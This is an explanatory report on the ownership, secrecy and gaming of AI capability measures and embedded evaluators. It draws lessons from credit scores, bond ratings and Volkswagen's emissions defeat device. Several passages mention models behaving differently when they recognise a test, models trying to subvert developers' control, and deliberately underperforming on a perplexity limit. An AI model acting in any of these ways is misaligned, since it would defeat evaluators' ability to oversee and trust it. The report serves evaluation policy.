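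*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would make the highest rating about 20 points too high on average. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. Training on such data raised one model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

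LMArena replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also said that the advantage from picking the best version shrinks as a released model collects new votes, and that the large training gain came from a different benchmark, scored by an LLM judge. The last two points are fair, but they don't address the unequal access. A developer that can try 27 versions on real visitors also learns which one is really the most popular. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

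In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta released a different version to the public, which came in around 32nd when LMArena tested it. The votes were genuine, but the second-place ranking misled readers who took it to describe the released model.

| Measure | Owner | Who pays | What is secret | Who has privileged access | Who can hold back results |
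|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI owns the commissioned problems; Epoch runs the test | OpenAI, for those problems | Most problems and solutions | OpenAI | Epoch for its own tests; OpenAI delayed disclosure of its role |
| Time horizons | METR | Donors; developers supply tokens | Most tasks | METR | METR |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch | Google DeepMind funded the founding paper | Little beyond some benchmarks' questions | Owners of those benchmarks | Epoch |
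| AECI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Most benchmarks | Anthropic, and METR during its assessment | Anthropic |
| Chatbot Arena | LMArena | Investors and paying developers | Results of private versions | Developers that test there | The developer, for versions it doesn't release |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. It says that a model can do damage inside the company long before release, that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and information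 about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic went further in the autumn. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promised several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In October 2026 it announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

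Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
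- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, have agreements of their own.

Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to set up the programme.

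Transluce's assignment matters most for measuring tools because it covers the tests themselves. An outsider who can read the questions and scoring instructions can judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which isn't possible from a published score alone. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it was not allowed to examine.

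### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first large test of these arrangements was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

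METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

The published evidence centres on the AECI, a measurement tool that belongs to Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, used it for the main estimate in its evaluation of the company. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

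METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included important intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR was free to publish its conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the missing material in general terms. But a reader who doubts the factor of two can't recalculate it from the full evidence.

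Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a leading company trains its models faster would help its competitors, and if the acceleration is dangerous, publishing them could make it worse. But the power to redact would also let a company remove embarrassing evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this, but METR can, which is the main benefit of the arrangement. A regulator with access to the full text would be a further safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the government would receive licensed verifiers' unredacted reports.

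Other facts show how much METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

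METR disclosed these conflicts itself, and there is little sign that they softened its findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Among other problems, it had found that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But outsiders can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make, and experiments in other industries give better evidence on whether dependence changes what testers report.

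The November review also showed that a company's public and private accounts can differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it made the estimate sound much further below two than it was.

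Developers also own the frameworks that set such thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework with a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new version no longer required safety tests of many fine-tuned models and that the list omitted this change. He could compare the two versions because the document had a date and a version number, but people outside a company cannot make that comparison for its internal benchmarks.

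Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These levels would help people who can't see the evidence, provided each level reflects what the auditor could examine and not only how long the audit took.

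### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text, which doesn't require test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use the results to set shared safety standards.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the log-loss would be 0.77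 and the perplexity 2.15. The model would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki published log-loss figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. The table gives some of them, as listed by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The perplexities were calculated on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Date | Log-loss | Perplexity |
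|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

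Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that log-loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a log-loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses one, and to adopt common limits that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He did not say what the limits should be, who would check the figures or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

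OpenAI calculated the figures on part of its internal code, which it had kept out of training. Anthropic and Google can't run their models on that code, so they can't produce comparable figures. They also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they have neither the code nor OpenAI's base models (the models before the later stages of training). OpenAI has a good reason to keep its source code private, but doing so makes the code a poor basis for a limit that binds its rivals.

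Without the private text, outsiders also can't settle questions about how to interpret the trend. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact, and that newer models may do better on code because developers now train them on more of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the shape is an artefact, but raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. None of this shows the figures are wrong. OpenAI gave up some secrecy to publish them, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the speed of a trend it described as a safety concern.

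### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Developers can also shift a model's loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Finally, a limit on loss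 would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

The first objection is strong, even though Kaplan illustrates it with an index that outsiders can't reproduce. OpenAI's figures support it, since GPT-4o and the much more capable o1 have the same loss. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would cover more of the risk, but each extra measure needs its own questions, scorer and threshold, and developers currently own many of those.

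### What a shared text would fix

If every developer ran its base model on the same passages, the results would no longer depend on whose code was easier to predict. The evaluator would still have to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 6 on a twelve-character text. A model that splits the text into six tokens has a log-loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into four has 1.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models 0.5 per character.

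Ivanov tried this on 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He used code, web pages and other texts published after the models' training data ended, and corrected for tokens. All three kinds of text led to much the same conclusion, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code may matter less than Ord feared. His method is a better basis for comparison than the companies' curves, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat it, although copyright prevented him from publishing the texts with his code.

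Using the shared text did not solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially since a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

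A cap on perplexity would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat, because developers would gain by making their models look worse. On a leaderboard, they gain by training on the test, which is why evaluators keep questions secret. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it was. A real developer might make its model slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test. Secrecy would still help, because it is harder to do badly on purpose on an unknown text, but the test would need a neutral owner who could replace the text and check for this kind of manipulation.

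Somebody would also have to run the test on base models that developers never release. Evaluators already inside the companies could do this on site. Under the October and November agreements, however, Anthropic or OpenAI could redact the resulting figure as confidential, so a common limit would need a rule that the figure must be published.

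## Credit scores and credit ratings: private measures written into rules

American financial rules have depended on private measures of risk in two separate markets for decades, so they offer a longer record than AI testing does. Consumer credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts, while bond ratings grade the companies, governments and securities that owe money to investors. Complaints about credit scores mostly concern wrong data and high prices. Bond ratings failed more seriously when rating agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities and later had to downgrade most of them.

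### What a FICO score is

The best-known credit score comes from the Fair Isaac Corporation, a listed company now known by its product's name, FICO. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's loans and payments from lenders and debt collectors. FICO's formula turns one bureau's records on a person into a number, usually between 300 and 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk.

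The score ranks people but doesn't give a probability of default, which also depends on the economy. In one large sample in *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the risk of default was about 5% at the median score of 714, over 60% at the lowest scores and almost nothing at the highest.

FICO publishes the five factors behind the score and their weights. Payment history counts for 35%, the amounts owed for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types for 10% each. FICO keeps the formula secret. Someone who misses a payment knows that it affects the largest factor, but can't work out from the weights how many points they will lose.

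FICO had more than 49 scoring models in 2012. Unlike the versions of Perspective, they have names or numbers, and lenders can keep using an old one. Mortgage lenders have used a set of models called Classic FICO for about two decades. This gave them stable scores, but the old models don't use some information that newer ones do, such as rent payments and whether a person's debts have been rising or falling.

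### How one company's score became compulsory

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and package them into securities, which they guarantee. The government has controlled both companies since 2008 through their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). A lender that can't sell them a loan has to keep the risk or find another buyer, so their purchasing conditions work much like regulation.

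Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) dates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's reliance on Classic FICO to the late 1990s. In 2012, Fannie Mae generally refused to buy loans made to people with scores below 620, and scores also affect the upfront fees on the loans it accepts. According to Baynes's *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (2026), the companies accepted no other score until recently. The FICO requirement came from their guides for lenders, not from Congress, but few lenders could ignore it.

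FICO could therefore raise its price without losing many customers. Bill Pulte, FHFA's director, said in September 2026 that the price had risen 1,800% since 2020 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). A score cost $10 in 2026, so his figure implies a 2020 price of about 53 cents. Ehsan (2026) reports in *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* that FICO's revenue from new mortgages rose 72% in its latest quarter while volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage. If volumes fell 8%, revenue per score rose by about 87%.

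The sums are small for each borrower, but lenders also pay for applicants who never complete a loan. A lender usually needs a score from all three bureaus, which costs about $30, and brokers said in January that a full set of credit reports cost more than $200. The owner of a benchmark that every licensed AI verifier had to use could raise its price in the same way, and developers would probably end up paying.

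### Errors in the files

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported to Congress in December 2012 on the first national study of credit reports to involve consumers, lenders, credit bureaus and FICO. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the design to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. With a trained assistant, 1,001 people reviewed a total of 2,968 of their credit reports. Participants who found a potentially serious error disputed it with the bureau. The researchers then obtained the reports again and compared the old scores with the new ones.

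In all, 262 people (26%) disputed something, 206 (21%) got a report changed and 129 (13%) saw their score change. About 5% moved into a lower-risk group, which would probably have made a loan cheaper. Most score changes were modest. The FTC reported that about one in 20 people had a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100.

The harm looks smaller when counted by report rather than by person. ClearanceJobs' *credit inaccuracies could cost you your security clearance* (2013) reports that corrections moved the person into a lower-risk group in 65 of the 2,968 reports, or about 2%. This share is the better measure of harm if a lender checks only one report, but the share of people is better if it checks all three.

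Only 3.9% of the people the researchers approached responded, according to PERC (2017), a research group that ran a similar study. Those who took part may have worried more about their credit than the average person. The researchers also counted any change as a confirmed error, although a bureau may delete a correct entry because the lender can't document it. Participants also had little reason to dispute errors in their favor. The study is therefore more reliable on how often errors hurt people than on how often files contain errors.

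FICO was part of the research team and calculated the new scores because only FICO could. The study took the formula as given, so it tested whether FICO had the right facts about people but not whether it drew the right conclusions from them. AI tests need both checks too. The bug that gave Gringras a false 48-point gap was in the code that extracted the answers, so even a perfect scorer would have produced the wrong result.

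### Scores that disagree

Congress asked the CFPB whether the scores that credit bureaus sold to consumers differed from the ones lenders saw. To compare the scoring formulas, the CFPB collected 200,000 files from each bureau, with five scores for each file. It sorted people into four credit categories, with boundaries at FICO scores of 620, 680 and 740 or their equivalents. The table gives the results for one bureau, including those for VantageScore, a rival to FICO that the three bureaus own jointly.

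| Scores compared | Same category | One category apart | Two or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO and the bureau's consumer score | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| VantageScore and the bureau's consumer score | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| FICO and VantageScore | 73% | 24% | 3% |

More than a quarter of people fell into a different category depending on whether the lender used FICO or VantageScore. The overall correlation between the two scores was 0.90, but among people with above-average scores it was only 0.52, and at another bureau it was 0.13. According to the CFPB, this is because it is much easier to tell a 20% risk of default from a 10% risk than to tell 2% from 1%.

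Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that safety benchmarks can also agree overall but disagree about the models that matter most to a regulator. Reporting agreement separately for the models near the threshold would help.

The CFPB compared the scores with one another, not with borrowers' later behavior, so it could not say which was more accurate. It advised people not to rely only on a score they had bought, and asked sellers to make clear that a lender might see a different one.

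### Disputing the facts without seeing the formula

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must send an adverse-action notice. The notice tells the person which bureau supplied the report, how to get a free copy and how to dispute mistakes in it. Since 2011, it has also had to include the score, if the lender used one, and the main factors that lowered it. FICO supplies these factors, such as card balances that are too close to their limits, along with the score.

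A rejected applicant can use this information to correct an error or pay off a card, but can't find out how many points each factor took off the score or challenge the weight FICO gives it. European courts have started to require fuller explanations. Even so, the American system provides some accountability while placing little burden on the formula's owner. In the FTC study, 79% of the people who filed a dispute got a change to their credit report.

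AI developers could have a similar right. A verifier could show a developer the answers it marked as unsafe, with a short reason for each, and let the developer contest them. This would keep the scorer secret but reveal some of the questions, so the verifier would have to replace those before the next test. Since developers, like borrowers, would only contest mistakes that hurt them, someone else would have to check a sample of the answers the scorer marked as safe.

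### From one score to two

The credit bureaus launched VantageScore in 2006. Congress began opening the mortgage market to it in 2018, with a law that lets Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require a credit score only if they have validated and approved the model behind it (Federal Register, 2019). FHFA's first draft of the rule would have excluded VantageScore because the bureaus, which own it, also supply the data that every score needs. The final version, from August 2019, let VantageScore apply for approval.

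FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model, 10T, in 2022, but lenders couldn't yet use either. On 8 July 2025, FHFA announced that lenders would be able to choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) reported four months later that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not yet accepting loans scored with VantageScore 4.0, and that lenders were waiting for the fee tables. A pilot with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and Pulte opened VantageScore to all lenders on 4 September, more than eight years after the law.

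VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages then rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to its own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). FICO's chief executive said in November that the company had seen no significant loss of volume. The two statements may both be true, since some lenders order both scores for every borrower. FHFA plans to fully admit FICO 10T and retire Classic FICO in September 2028.

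VantageScore is much cheaper than FICO's score. TransUnion has promised to charge 99 cents for it through 2028, and Equifax will charge $1 through 2027, according to Nunes (2026), in *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027*. The bureaus can afford this because they also sell the credit reports. FICO has kept its price at $10 for lenders that join a special programme, and is moving to prices that it negotiates with each customer.

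A network of independent lenders asked FICO on 25 November to delay the new prices until at least April because many members still didn't know what they would pay in January. Sexton (2026) reports in *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time* that FICO replied that resellers set the final price and that the lenders had misunderstood its terms. Competition has given lenders a cheap alternative, but so far it has made FICO's own price harder to work out.

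It may also have weakened the measure. Previously, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Since 1 October, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have used the same fee table for both scores without that adjustment. Yet one lender reported borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A lender that sees both scores before choosing can use whichever brings the lower fee. Suppose both scores are right on average but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher of the two will be about 11 points too high on average, even though neither company has done anything wrong. Picking the best of several private versions on Chatbot Arena has the same effect.

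Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will see which borrowers default, so they can find out how much this matters and change the fees. In July 2026, the two companies also released historical FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 scores for loans from about 2013 to 2025 (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*). Anyone can now compare those scores with how the loans turned out, without seeing either formula.

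### How regulators came to depend on bond ratings

A bond rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower won't pay its bondholders in full and on time. On the scale used by S&P, one of the three largest agencies, grades run from AAA down to D, and BBB− or better counts as "investment grade". American bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s, but the modern system dates from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules to let securities firms hold less capital against losses on bonds with good grades from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

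The SEC did not define the term. Its staff recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and judged later applicants largely by whether investors already used their ratings widely. This made it hard for a new agency to qualify, since investors had little use for ratings that didn't count under the rules. A few did, but by 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Meanwhile, other regulators had written the same agencies' ratings into rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds.

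In 2006, Congress replaced this informal system with registration, but it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or rating methods. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having an official approve a verifier's benchmarks, but that advantage would largely disappear if wide use were enough for approval, as it was for rating agencies.

At first, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' printed manuals. Around 1970, the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, suggests several reasons, including the spread of photocopiers, which let investors share a manual instead of buying one. The agencies now depended on income from the companies they graded. Field trials in other industries have tested this arrangement directly.

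### Top grades for mortgage securities

The conflict became more serious when banks began to sell large numbers of mortgage-backed securities. A bank would put thousands of home loans into a pool and divide the income into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it were gone. In a $100 million pool with an $80 million top layer, losses had to exceed $20 million before investors at the top lost anything.

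Whether that layer deserved an AAA grade depended on how likely the loans were to default together. Suppose each default costs half the value of the loan. If 10% of borrowers default, the pool loses $5 million and the top layer loses nothing. If house prices fall across the country and 50% default, the pool loses $25 million and the top layer loses $5 million. The agencies had little evidence about the second case because their data came mostly from years in which house prices rose.

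The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had graded AAA in 2006. A Senate subcommittee found that more than 90% of AAA subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk status, meaning below investment grade.

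Downgrades overstate how much money investors lost. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracks payments through the end of 2013 on mortgage securities that had no government-backed guarantee. Those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average, which was too much for the safest grade but far less than the downgrades suggest. But because the rules tied capital requirements to ratings, a downgrade could force a bank or insurer to raise money or sell, even if the security was still paying. Many institutions had to do so at the same time because they relied on the same few agencies.

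The agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities made by repackaging other debts. One leading agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its main model supported, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The characteristics of the securities did not readily explain the adjustments. Approving an AI verifier's scorer would not prevent this kind of error if staff could overrule the scorer. A regulator would also need a record of each exception and the reason for it.

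### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gave every federal agency a year to find the references to credit ratings in its regulations. The agencies then had to replace them with their own standards of creditworthiness. The work took longer than Congress had planned. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for securities firms at the end of 2013 and from its main rule for money-market funds in 2015.

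Bank regulators replaced the investment-grade requirement with a written definition, under which the risk of default must be low and the bank must expect full and timely repayment. Each bank judges whether its own investments meet this definition, which gives it a reason to be generous. For capital requirements, regulators used simpler rules. Under the standard approach, a bank must hold the same capital against a loan to a very safe company as against a loan to a shaky one. The requirement no longer depends on a private grade, but it is a less informative measure of risk.

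The law appears to have removed ratings from federal regulations more successfully than from practice. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner studied the instructions that investors give to bond-fund managers and found that ratings remained in wide use after the crisis. The three largest agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings, according to the SEC's figures. When the Federal Reserve set up a programme in March 2020 to buy corporate bonds, it used the major agencies' ratings to decide which companies qualified. Section 939A covers regulations, so the terms of an emergency programme could still refer to ratings.

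In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set the capital that insurers needed for mortgage securities and hired PIMCO, a large bond investor, to estimate the losses. This replaced one private measure with another, but the regulators paid for the new one. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, found that the new system left out the extra capital for unexpected losses. Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded investments. PIMCO's estimates may have been better than the ratings, but the regulators used them in a more lenient formula.

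Dodd-Frank also exposed rating agencies to more legal risk for inaccurate ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found no sign that corporate bond ratings became more accurate. The agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. This complicates the case for making AI verifiers liable for negligence, since a verifier that fears lawsuits may reject safe models to protect itself.

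### Competition between agencies

Ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch took a substantial share of the market they had dominated, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). Some reformers hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch gained more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two older agencies' ratings across industries. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

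The pattern may arise because issuers could take their business to a more generous agency, but Fitch did not enter industries at random. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) argues that other differences between industries explain the pattern, and finds no effect of Fitch's share after accounting for them. The result is therefore unsettled, though it is still a serious warning.

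Competition from an agency paid by investors rather than issuers seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that after one such agency, Egan-Jones, began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in the company's credit risk. Egan-Jones had no reason to please issuers, and investors could compare its ratings with S&P's.

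The regulatory-markets proposal for AI also relies on competition, but under the FRONTIER Act developers would choose the verifier, so its position would be closer to Fitch's than to Egan-Jones's. A second verifier chosen by the government would have less reason to be lenient, and the bill's power to order a new assessment could allow for one.

### What finance can check and AI often can't

Credit scores go out of date much more slowly than AI benchmarks, partly because borrowers don't study millions of credit files to learn how to get a high score. A mortgage lender can get useful rankings from a twenty-year-old formula, so FHFA could take eight years to admit a second score, but an AI regulator could not take that long to replace a test.

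The larger difference is in the outcomes available for checking a score. Suppose that two credit scores rank the same 100,000 loans, and 2,000 of the borrowers later default. If one score placed 1,000 of the defaulters in its riskiest tenth and the other placed only 800 there, the first is better at finding the riskiest loans, and anyone with these figures can tell without seeing the formulas. Regulators could run a similar check for common AI harms such as fraud, by comparing models' scores on a fraud test with how often criminals use each model for fraud, provided developers collected and shared the data.

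There is no such record for catastrophic risks, which resemble the AAA mortgage securities more than consumer loans. Those securities were fairly new, the losses that mattered were rare, and a single cause could produce all of them at once. As long as house prices rose, nearly every top grade looked correct, so years of good results were little evidence that the agencies had judged the danger well.

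Evaluators can still check parts of a test for catastrophic risk. They can ask experts whether a scorer judged an answer correctly, or measure how much a model helps people with a harmless task that needs similar skills. But to estimate the chance of a disaster from those results, they have to extrapolate well beyond their evidence, as the rating agencies did with mortgage securities, and the agencies had decades of data on ordinary mortgages to start from.

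## Emissions testing: the Volkswagen case and trials of who pays the tester

Carmakers can study an emissions test in detail because governments publish the procedure, whereas borrowers rarely know enough about a credit formula to exploit it. Volkswagen used that knowledge to sell diesel cars that ran cleanly during the test but not on the road. Economists have also used inspections of factories and cars to measure how much a tester's results depend on who hires it and how many competitors it has. Evidence from the rating agencies had only partly settled these questions.

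### A car that recognised the test

In the standard American test, a technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule that sets the speed for each second. The schedule covers about 11 miles and never exceeds 57 miles an hour. Instruments measure the pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and aggravate lung disease. Because every car follows the same schedule, regulators can compare the results. But the test is also easy to recognise, because few real journeys match the schedule and the technician doesn't turn the steering wheel.

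Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the conditions of an emissions test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

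The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, knew that diesels in Europe emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The study that exposed Volkswagen's cars began as its attempt to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, by testing diesels built for the stricter American limits, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the work. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall.

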